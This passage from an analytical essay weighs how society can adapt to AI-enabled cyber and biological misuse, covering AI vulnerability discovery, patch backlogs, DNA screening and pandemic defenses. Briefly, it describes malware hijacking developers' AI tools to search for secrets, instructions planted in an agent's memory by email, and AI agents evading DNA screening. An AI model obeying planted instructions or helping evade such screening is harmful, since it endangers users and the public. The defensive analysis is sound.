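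Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want to delay open releases by only a year or two, which she would welcome. The main disagreement is over permanent bans, such as the one on expert virologist models. A permanent ban makes most sense if no adequate defense will ever exist, because a delay would then only postpone the harm. But the ban would have to bind every capable developer in every country, and the number of those developers grows as training gets cheaper.

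Even a short delay needs Chinese cooperation, because Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes common American and Chinese safety guidelines, so that malicious users cannot choose the country with the weakest rules. Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan, supports the proposal but warns that computers and biology laboratories are harder to monitor than nuclear plants, which are large and easy to recognize.

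Delaying the release of open models also hurts defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Its chief executive argues that the same systems could stop millions of other attacks. A critic quoted in the article replies that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

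### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

A five-year wait for a defense is less discouraging if something else can limit the damage sooner. Bernardi and colleagues describe how AI leads to harm in five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider consequences. Chip controls and delayed releases act on the first two steps. Adaptation means anything that reduces the damage after a capability has spread.

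"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoidance, defense and remedy. Avoidance makes people less able or less willing to attempt an attack, defense makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the consequences of a successful attack. To counter terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid, for example, governments can agree to pursue attackers across borders (avoidance), operators can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems (defense), and hospitals can install backup power while engineers practice restarting the grid (remedy).

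Each of these measures has its own $T$. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that new grid equipment takes five years but every hospital can have backup power in 18 months. With a 12-month buffer, there would be a four-year period when attackers could cut the power, but only in the first six months would that leave hospitals without electricity. The best way to use a short buffer may therefore be to start with a quick remedy that saves most of the lives, then build the slow defense.

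People also have to choose these measures in time. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to repeatedly identify a risk, find possible responses, and put the best ones in place while checking whether they work. Each step uses up part of the buffer, and knowing about a danger does not guarantee action. Governments, for example, took decades to act against smoking after its harms were well understood.

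### If progress is very fast

Toner writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" of adapting if AI advances so quickly that several new kinds of misuse, economic upheaval and an international crisis all arrive within a few years. Even a single threat could do enormous damage if the buffer is too short or the defense is too difficult.

She also worries that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Something like this is possible. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its improvement came from post-training, the additional training a developer gives a model after its main training. GLM-5.2 was already public, so anyone with enough skill, data and computing power could have tried to improve it in the same way.

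Faster progress would probably shorten the buffer. In early 2026, open-weight models were eight points, or about four months, behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. If they stayed eight points behind while the frontier moved twice as fast, the lead would shrink to two months. The lead could grow instead if the leading companies' own AI sped up their research and other developers could not keep pace. Manufacturing and construction will not automatically speed up along with AI research.

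Unfinished defenses would then accumulate. If one new dangerous capability appears each year, each takes five years to defend against, and the buffer is 12 months, society is exposed to about four at any time. If new capabilities appear twice as often and the buffer halves, that number rises to nine, and the defenses against all of them would need many of the same engineers, regulators and factories.

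## Software security: finding flaws and installing repairs

If defenders can catch up with AI-equipped attackers, they should do so first in software, because they can repair it without building anything. By late 2026 they had not caught up. AI was finding serious flaws far faster than people could fix them, and many organizations installed the fixes weeks or even years after attackers had learned about the flaws. Well-maintained software will probably become much safer, but that won't do much to protect a water utility that cannot update its equipment or a company whose employee gives a password to a stranger.

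Before a flaw stops being dangerous, people have to find it and confirm that it is real, the program's maintainers have to write a repair and release it as a patch, and everyone who uses the program has to install the patch. An attacker only has to learn about the flaw, write an exploit (a working method of attack) and find someone who hasn't installed the patch yet.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

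Until the spring of 2026, Anthropic's models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues measured the change using flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' programs. Mozilla had patched all of these flaws in the next version. Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, produced working exploits 181 times. The exploits were tested against that component running alone, so a real attacker would also have had to get past the browser's other protections.

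Mythos Preview could also break into fully patched software. Carlini and colleagues ran several models on about a thousand open-source programs and graded the worst failure each model could cause on a five-step scale. Two earlier models each reached the third step once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, complete control, on ten programs.

University researchers soon built harder tests, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome engine that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 of them, and no other model fully exploited any under the same conditions. ExploitGym contains 898 known flaws in widely used software. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 and Opus 4.6 with 15, although the testers had switched off some of the software's protections.

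Using the model takes little skill or money. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit overnight and found a complete one the next morning. About a thousand searches of the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws, including one that was 27 years old.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, so there was little reason to expect other companies' models to lack it for long. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models at this level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. By one measure it took less time, since five other models had completed the British AI Security Institute's simulated network attack by July.

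The security writer Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos Preview was ever so far ahead. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he calls it untrue that the model finds flaws better than others do. The two university benchmarks can't settle this, because they test only whether a model can exploit flaws it is given. Mozilla did find more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, but it may also have searched harder. If Schneier is right, attackers already had comparable search tools in April, and defenders' head start was shorter than Anthropic believed.

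### The comparison with fuzzers

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually by directing their resources more efficiently and fixing bugs before new code is released. They think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly, and they warn that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless". They do not say when the transition will end.

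Carlini and colleagues cite fuzzers as a precedent. These tools feed a program huge amounts of random input to see what makes it crash. When fuzzers came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster. Fuzzers did help attackers, but defenders now run them constantly on important open-source software, and Carlini and colleagues consider them critical to its security.

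The comparison is reasonable for finding flaws. But a fuzzer only produces a crash, and a skilled person then has to work out whether the crash is useful for an attack, which few people have ever been able to do. Mythos Preview does both jobs, so it helps an unskilled attacker much more than a fuzzer did. It also helps defenders more, since it found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

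### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. As it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and seven other launch partners, along with more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

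According to Anthropic's May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The project later expanded to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. By July, the count of verified flaws had passed 129,000. In October, Anthropic moved the project's members into its wider program for vetted security professionals.

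Companies that own their code seem to repair it quickly. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws that the model found in Firefox 150. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. But Anthropic has mostly published totals and selected examples of its partners' flaws, partly because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share has been fixed, which is one of Schneier's complaints.

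### Repairs fall behind discoveries

The public record is much better for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) runs a dashboard that counts the flaws its models have found in this software and tracks their repair. The table compares its figures for November with those for May.

| Open-source flaws found with Anthropic's models | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
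|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled. The true increase may be slightly larger, because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the later count (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

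Most of the possible flaws never reached a maintainer. Anthropic sends them first to outside security firms, which reproduce each one and write a report. By November these firms had reviewed only 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, and Anthropic had passed on 1,862 of those. It sent another 3,225 to maintainers without the outside check. AI can help with checking too, and Anthropic uses a second copy of the model to filter out trivial findings. But the company still wants a person to confirm most reports, because maintainers were already receiving many worthless ones written by AI.

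Writing the repair is the next bottleneck. Open-source maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, its customers used the tool with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs depend on volunteers and have to go through a formal disclosure process. So AI can speed up repair a lot when the person using it also has the authority and time to approve the result.

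The backlog may look worse than it is, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and many reports were recent. The model also overrates the severity of some flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both the model and the maintainers had assessed. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program, examined five findings and found that only one was a real vulnerability. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but his figures come from Anthropic's own records.

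He also found that those records were inconsistent. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws at the time, while the detailed list behind it showed 202. The exact pace of repairs is therefore hard to determine, but there is still a backlog. Even if half of the 5,087 reports were worthless and every known patch fixed a real flaw, more than 1,900 real flaws would remain unpatched.

Delay also gives other people time to find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. If honest researchers are rediscovering flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet reported, attackers with similar tools can find them too.

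### Installing the patch

When a vendor releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack systems that haven't installed it yet. Rescorla worried about this in 2004, and AI has made it easier to work backward from a patch to an exploit. Microsoft (2026) therefore warns security chiefs that a patch also reveals the flaw it fixes, and that how quickly they install a patch matters more than whether one exists.

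DIGIT's *Microsoft Reveals How Quickly AI Is Weaponising Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that the median time between a flaw's discovery "in the wild" and somebody turning it into a usable attack has fallen to well below 24 hours. But organizations can take 30 to 60 days to repair critical flaws in internet-facing systems.

Microsoft says the time between a flaw's public disclosure and its use against victims has shrunk to less than ten days. This is separate from the 24-hour figure, which does not measure the time until attackers use a flaw on victims. By either measure, attackers are much faster than a typical organization.

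If attackers begin using a flaw five days after its disclosure and an organization takes 45 days to repair it, the organization is vulnerable for 40 days. If AI let attackers strike on the day of disclosure, that would rise to 45 days. If the organization instead worked twice as fast, it would fall to about 18. Once a flaw is public, defenders have much more to gain from further speed than attackers do, which is one of the better reasons to expect the danger to fall.

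But the number of flaws is rising too. Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) counts nearly 40,000 newly published flaws in the first half of 2026. If an organization faces two critical flaws a month and takes 45 days to fix each one, it has three open at any time. If the number of critical flaws per month doubles, it has to fix each one in half the time to keep the number open at three.

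Attackers use only a small share of published flaws. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added just over 110 flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to have used. Even if CISA missed nine out of ten of the flaws attackers used, they would be using only a few percent of those published. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) also finds that real attacks concentrate on a small, damaging subset, and advises organizations to repair the most likely targets first. This works as long as attackers remain selective. They may have been selective mainly because exploits were hard to write, in which case AI that made them easy to write would make the other published flaws dangerous too.

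Many attackers don't need new flaws. Microsoft looked at five of the flaws that its products most often detected attackers using. A single flaw disclosed in 2020 accounted for 58% of those detections, so anyone still vulnerable to it has had years to act.

Repairs take longest to install in places like power stations and waterworks. AI might eventually help operators repair software that no longer has a maker, since Mythos Preview can analyze programs without their source code. But the operators would still have to test any repair on physical equipment that people depend on. If a plant never updates a controller, attackers can exploit its flaws for as long as it stays in use, which could be 20 years.

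For such equipment, basic precautions like two-factor authentication and good activity logs matter more than patches. Anthropic recommends these precautions because they help even when a patch arrives late, but small utilities often lack them.

### Recorded attacks that used AI

In less than a year, attackers went from using AI as an assistant to letting it run parts of an attack. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers used AI to help coordinate their work. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed whole attacks against networks that nobody was defending, in laboratory tests. In July, the security company Sysdig documented JADEPUFFER, which Microsoft describes as the first recorded case of automated ransomware extortion.

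Microsoft has since seen similar AI-run intrusions. The attackers consistently got in through internet-facing services with known software flaws, so prompt patching would have shut them out. The attacker who used hundreds of AI agents against the PaperCut printing software also relied on flaws that were already public.

Microsoft finds that AI-run attacks are still uncommon and that people still direct most complex intrusions. Coker (2026) reports in *Microsoft*, an article on the same findings, that the company sees greater speed and scale but no new methods of attack. After breaking in, attackers can now do some tasks, such as finding passwords and copying data, in minutes instead of days.

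Speed can determine whether an attack succeeds even when its methods are old, as in Lohn's model of layered defenses. A security team that reviews alarms every morning could stop an intruder who needs a week, but not one who needs 20 minutes.

Attackers have also used malware called "s1ngularity" to take over AI tools that programmers had installed on their computers and make them search for passwords and other secrets. The malware leaked about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims.

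### Whether total damage has risen

Nobody has shown that AI has raised the total damage from cyberattacks. *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026) cites an IBM study that found an average cost of $4.99 million per data breach, 12% more than a year earlier. But the total cost would have stayed about the same if the number of breaches fell by 11% over that year.

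Estimates of the total cost of cybercrime are so rough that a real increase of 10% or 20% could easily go unnoticed. Anthropic suggested in April that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year, but called the figure hard to estimate.

Microsoft's records show attackers changing how they get in. In a year, the share of incidents that began with an attack on a public-facing application rose from 15% to 24%, and the share that began with phishing (deceptive messages) rose from 7% to 23%. Coker links the first change to AI that finds flaws and the second to AI that writes convincing messages. Both explanations are plausible, but these figures are shares of the incidents Microsoft handled, and they could rise even if the number of attacks did not.

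By September, attacks had not risen after the summer's record number of new patches. One reason, besides the defenders' head start, may be that attackers can still make enough money from flaws disclosed in 2020.

None of the recorded attacks came close to killing thousands of people. This is weak evidence about catastrophic misuse, because most of the attackers wanted money or secrets rather than mass death. Still, access to capable AI has not yet led to frequent large disasters, at least while most of the strongest models remained restricted.

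### Checking code before anyone uses it

The long-run case for defenders depends mostly on finding flaws before release. Garfinkel and Dafoe model attackers and defenders as searching the same program at the same time, but a developer can search new code before any attacker sees it. If a program has 100 flaws and the developer removes 90 before release, attackers can find at most 10. Microsoft built an AI system called MDASH to find and help repair flaws because, in its view, risk builds up between the day a company releases code and the day someone reviews it.

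A check can find only the flaws that the model running it is able to detect. Firefox 148 had been searched with Opus 4.6, yet two versions later Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find more than ten times as many flaws. Some of those may have been introduced after the first search, but most probably were not. A program that passes today's best check may still contain flaws that next year's models can find. By then, there will be copies all over the world, and some won't get the update. Developers can limit this danger by getting each new model before attackers do and using it to search their old code again.

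Programming languages that prevent common kinds of memory error also help, since such errors account for most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe. But programmers sometimes have to switch this protection off, and Mythos Preview found a resulting memory error in a program written in one of these languages. It could not turn the error into a working exploit.

Formal verification could give more lasting protection. It means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. If the proof is sound and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes, no future model can make the program violate the specification. AI could make such proofs much easier to produce, and a simple program can check each step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

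A proof that software meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. Suppose a hospital proves that its software shows patient records only to someone logged in as a doctor. A thief who logs in with a doctor's password can still see the records without the software violating its specification.

### Buterin's falling bug rates

Vitalik Buterin's response to the AI 2027 scenario includes a trend line showing bugs per thousand lines of code falling over time, at least for software written with the best security techniques. He expects the decline to continue until developers find all the bugs before release. The trend line comes from a survey by an AI research tool, so it can't support a precise forecast, but the direction is believable.

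A lower rate of bugs per line does not guarantee fewer bugs, because the amount of code will grow. If the rate falls to a tenth and AI writes ten times as much code, the number of bugs stays the same. Mozilla has also warned that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, which is another reason to doubt that the number will fall.

Buterin accepts part of this. He expects people to use much of the gain from AI to write more software when security isn't critical, and he thinks flaws will persist where it is hard to specify exactly what a program should do. He argues that neither problem applies to the systems that keep people alive, because their owners will insist on the highest standard.

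His argument is weakest here. Owners of such systems already have strong reasons to want secure software, yet many still run programs that are decades old. Better techniques protect a waterworks only after someone pays to replace its old software. His argument is much stronger for phones, browsers and large cloud services, whose makers can update almost every copy within days.

### Passwords and deceived users

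Better code also leaves other ways into a system open. In data from Microsoft's security team, 30% of break-ins began when a user ran something malicious, and another 20% began with a valid account. A trick called ClickFix persuades people to run an attacker's commands. Microsoft detected it on more than 1.1 million devices between February and early May 2026, roughly an eightfold increase.

If public-facing applications had no security flaws, the 24% of incidents that now start in them would stop, but some of those attackers would switch to tricking people. Secure software would still limit what they could do next, because an intruder with one employee's password often needs to exploit a software flaw to reach the most sensitive systems.

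Passkeys are a good technical remedy for stolen passwords. They replace passwords with a secret stored on the user's device and work only on the genuine website, so a user can't give one away on a fake site. Organizations can also give each account less access. Microsoft's testers say that most of what they exploit "has nothing to do with AI" and comes from accounts with too much access. Many organizations still haven't adopted these remedies, though they are old and effective.

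Meanwhile, companies are giving attackers a new target, AI agents. According to Microsoft, 88% of enterprises are experimenting with them. An attacker can plant false instructions in an agent's memory by sending it an email. Requiring a person to approve the agent's actions is only a partial defense, because Microsoft's testers saw people ignore the approval requests.

### The National Academies and CSET

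In 2026 the U.S. National Academies, which advise the American government on science, convened experts to assess how AI affects cybersecurity. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to favor attackers in the near term, because attackers can compress their work into fewer and faster steps. Defenders find this harder, since they have to coordinate several teams and avoid breaking the systems they protect. The experts foresee a "period of elevated risk" and think limits on access to models can give defenders some time but won't last.

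The National Academies think AI could give defenders a structural advantage in the longer term. Many organizations now test their security only occasionally. AI could continuously search for flaws, repair them and watch for intruders, using an up-to-date picture of the whole network. This works better the more defenders can see of their own systems, and outsiders can't easily get the same view.

The National Academies' consultation compares the present with the late 1990s, when people connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. Better practices followed, but only after serious incidents and a long period of weak security. The consultation says the defenders' advantage depends on sustained investment and better incentives. It also notes that there are no widely accepted ways to measure how good AI is at attack or defense, and it offers no formal findings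 or recommendations.

Lohn's 2025 study for CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, did not conclude that either attackers or defenders would have the advantage overall. This is compatible with the National Academies' assessment because a company that can monitor its whole network and update it overnight could gain the advantage they describe, while a small utility remains in the dangerous period for decades.

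Neither group says when the danger will peak. Microsoft comes closest, forecasting that the number of known but unpatched flaws will rise sharply for several years before it declines. An early sign of the decline would be maintainers patching flaws as fast as people report them. Between May and November 2026, Anthropic counted more than six newly reported open-source flaws for every one that maintainers patched.

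## Biological defenses against engineered pandemics

Respirators and clean indoor air would slow almost any airborne disease, including one that nobody has seen before. They are probably the best defenses against an engineered pandemic, and vaccines alone would probably arrive too late to stop a fast outbreak. But people have to make the respirators and install the air-cleaning equipment before the pandemic starts, and few buildings or households were ready in 2026.

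Mozilla can repair most copies of Firefox within days because the browser downloads its own updates. Vaccinating people takes longer because a factory has to make each dose and a nurse has to give it to somebody who agrees to take it. Computer worms spread by themselves, as pathogens do, but an infected computer, unlike a person, can be restored from a backup.

How fast a contagious disease spreads also determines how fast defenders must respond. If cases double every three days, 100 infections become about 100,000 in a month, so a response that starts a month late faces about a thousand times as many infections.

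### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Making a dangerous pathogen takes laboratory skill, and AI models do very well on written tests of it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI. Models also help beginners with computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI and the internet got over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet.

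The largest trial of physical laboratory work found much less benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that imitate the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless one. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Both groups received safety training but no other laboratory instruction.

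Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. On one of the core tasks, growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, people with AI were also more likely to get that far. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

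Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a higher estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that models of the same period were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one controlled trial in which the uplift was 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. That trial scored written plans, which are easier to get right than an experiment. The paper also lists an Anthropic laboratory test with eight people, which found no evidence of a benefit.

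*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyzes the large trial and makes its result less reassuring. It examines participants' chats and notebooks from a task in which they had to choose materials before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, which makes their success rate 41% (12 of 29). The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 29 may have been more capable than the others, so better advice would not necessarily bring everyone up to 41%.

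Newer models therefore need their own laboratory trials. In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection was still at an early stage of this work. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether its new model helped novices write a plan better than Kimi K3 did, a model anyone can already download. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

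Attackers may also need less manual skill than people assume. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Automation could reduce the need further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments with DNA. People still had to build and supply the laboratory and deal with some equipment failures, and its demonstrations did not involve living cells.

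Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts what the 2025 trial would find. The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure, and virologists forecast 40%. The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the trial's results and 0.2% afterward.

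When they then imagined that a new trial had found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. They therefore judged that a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would only roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs materials, patience and a wish to kill.

### Amodei's case that attack has the advantage

Amodei worries more about biological attacks than about any other destruction that individuals and small groups could cause with AI. The people who could cause a pandemic today are mostly highly trained, with good careers and a lot to lose, and hardly any of them want to kill millions. People who do want to rarely have the ability, and Amodei fears that AI will give it to them.

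Amodei thinks the best objection is that disturbed people and violent groups may not use AI's help to build a biological weapon. Working for months on a weapon that might infect its maker takes more patience than most disturbed people have, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent groups. He would bet against an attack happening immediately after one becomes widely possible. But he considers this weak protection across millions of people over several years, since some terrorists have been very patient and a single successful attack could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

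Amodei also argues that defenders are at a disadvantage once an outbreak begins, because the pathogen spreads by itself while they have to detect it and then organize vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Much of the damage would happen before they finished. He concludes that preventing attacks will have to be the main defense until technology improves.

Anthropic's prevention measures include a filter that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons, which accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. No law required such filters when Amodei wrote the essay, and he worries that companies will drop them to save money. Even if companies keep them, filters can delay attackers only until an open-weight model is good enough to help them.

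Amodei's argument about speed is strong for vaccines, treatments and anything else that has to start after the pathogen has been released. It applies much less to an air filter already running in a school, which removes particles whether or not anyone knows about the outbreak.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make custom DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This is one of the few defenses that could stop an attacker before there is any pathogen to release.

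Many DNA synthesis companies screen their orders badly or not at all. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. The nonprofits SecureDNA and IBBIS offer free screening software, so a company's main expense is paying staff to review suspicious orders. A company could probably start screening within months.

Legislation has been slower. Amodei noted in January 2026 that no American federal rule required companies to screen orders. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan, summarized in Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, calls for institutions with federal research funding to buy only from companies that screen. That rule would not apply to a terrorist paying privately, but it could still make an attack harder, because a company that wants universities as customers might find it simplest to screen every order.

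AI can also help people evade the screening itself. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert in a test of this. Screening against a list of known sequences can miss a new design, so the company Fourth Eon Biosecurity is developing software that predicts what a piece of DNA would do. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Fourth Eon as one of the first users of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biology. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, and The Course Correct, a blog on catastrophic risks, points out that the safety features of these machines are hard to regulate.

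### Detecting an outbreak early

Ordinary laboratory tests look for a particular pathogen, so they can't find an unknown one. Untargeted sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a patient swab, and software then looks for anything new or growing quickly.

If cases double every three days, detecting an outbreak ten days sooner leaves a tenth as many cases to deal with. Gains of this size are realistic. In the winter of 2021–22, an American program that tested volunteers arriving at airports found two new forms of the Omicron variant 7 and 43 days before anyone else in the country reported them. But the program was looking for variants of a known virus, which is easier than recognizing a new one.

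*Threat Net* (Sharma et al., 2023) modeled a network of American hospitals that would sequence samples from patients with respiratory illness. It estimated that the network could detect a new disease like Covid after about 80 infections nationwide, at a cost of $400 million to $800 million a year. Hospitals would be much slower to notice a disease that spread for months before making people ill, so sewage would be a better place to look for it. Since the sequencing technology already exists, a country could probably build a basic network in a year or two. In June 2026, however, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* still treated such early-warning systems as something to build.

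Detection protects nobody by itself. It makes the other defenses start sooner, and governments can waste the extra days by waiting for certainty.

### Respirators

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters the air its wearer breathes in. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-face respirator cuts exposure at least tenfold. Reusable ones made of rubber or silicone cost roughly $30 and last for years with replacement filters.

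The effect of masks on a whole population depends on how many people wear them. In a trial covering about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, researchers gave out masks and encouraged people to use them, which raised mask wearing from 13% to 42%. Confirmed Covid cases with symptoms fell by about 9%. Most of the masks were surgical masks, which leak around the edges, and more than half of the people still weren't wearing a mask properly during the campaign. A much deadlier disease would probably persuade more people to wear one.

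Fifty million reusable respirators, enough for a large share of America's essential workers, would cost about $1.5 billion at $30 each. Workers could have them within days if the government had stored them locally. If the government waited for an outbreak, factories would need months to make them, and other countries would be trying to buy them too. A stockpile for all essential workers was still a proposal in 2026.

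### Cleaner indoor air

Most respiratory infections happen indoors. Ventilation replaces indoor air, filters remove particles from it, and ultraviolet lamps inactivate germs in it. Far-UVC is a kind of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin and eyes, so lamps can shine it into occupied rooms.

In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, far-UVC lamps reduced live bacteria in the air by about 98%. Results in ordinary buildings are less impressive. In an Australian trial published in 2025, nursing homes had about 9% fewer respiratory infections during periods with germicidal ultraviolet lamps, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The lamps were in shared areas, but residents can also catch diseases in their bedrooms or from staff who lean over them.

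Someone can put a portable filter in a room the same day for a few hundred dollars, but equipping a country is a much larger project. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, with 97 billion square feet of floor space. One $1,000 lamp for every 500 square feet would cost about $190 billion, before counting installation or homes. That is only about 1% of the $16 trillion that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers expected Covid to cost the country.

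Even with enough money, making and installing air-cleaning equipment for most buildings would probably take years. Companies already sell far-UVC lamps, but in 2026 Amodei and OpenAI still treated air cleaning as a technology that needed more development.

### Vaccines and drugs

Vaccines are the most effective defense once people have them. The first mRNA vaccines prevented about 95% of symptomatic Covid cases in their original trials. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid vaccines saved 14 to 20 million lives in their first year of use. The American program to develop and buy them cost more than $10 billion.

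Designing a vaccine is already quick. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. Testing and manufacturing took until December, and a year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. AI that shortened the design stage from days to minutes would hardly have changed this. AI could help more by choosing better candidates, so that fewer fail in trials, or by speeding up manufacturing.

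The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization within 100 days of scientists identifying a new threat. That would be about three times as fast as for Covid, but it might still be too slow. If nothing slowed the outbreak, 100 cases that doubled every three days would exceed the world's population in 80 days. A real outbreak would slow as fewer people remained to be infected, but a vaccine that arrived at that stage would protect few people.

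Drugs can also arrive late. Pfizer's Covid pill Paxlovid cut hospital admissions and deaths by almost 90% in unvaccinated people at high risk who took it early, but it didn't reach patients until two years into the pandemic. Governments can stockpile drugs and vaccines against known threats, but an attacker can choose a pathogen the stockpile doesn't cover.

The United States has also cut back on the fastest vaccine technology. In August 2025 its health department ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

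### Buterin's multiplication

Partial defenses can stop an epidemic if there are enough of them. An outbreak grows when the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. For measles, among the most contagious diseases known, estimates of this number are usually between 12 and 18 where nobody is immune.

Vitalik Buterin suggests that better air could reduce transmission by a factor of 4, rapid testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and a boost to people's respiratory immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these reduce it by a factor of 18, so a disease that starts at 15 falls below 1:

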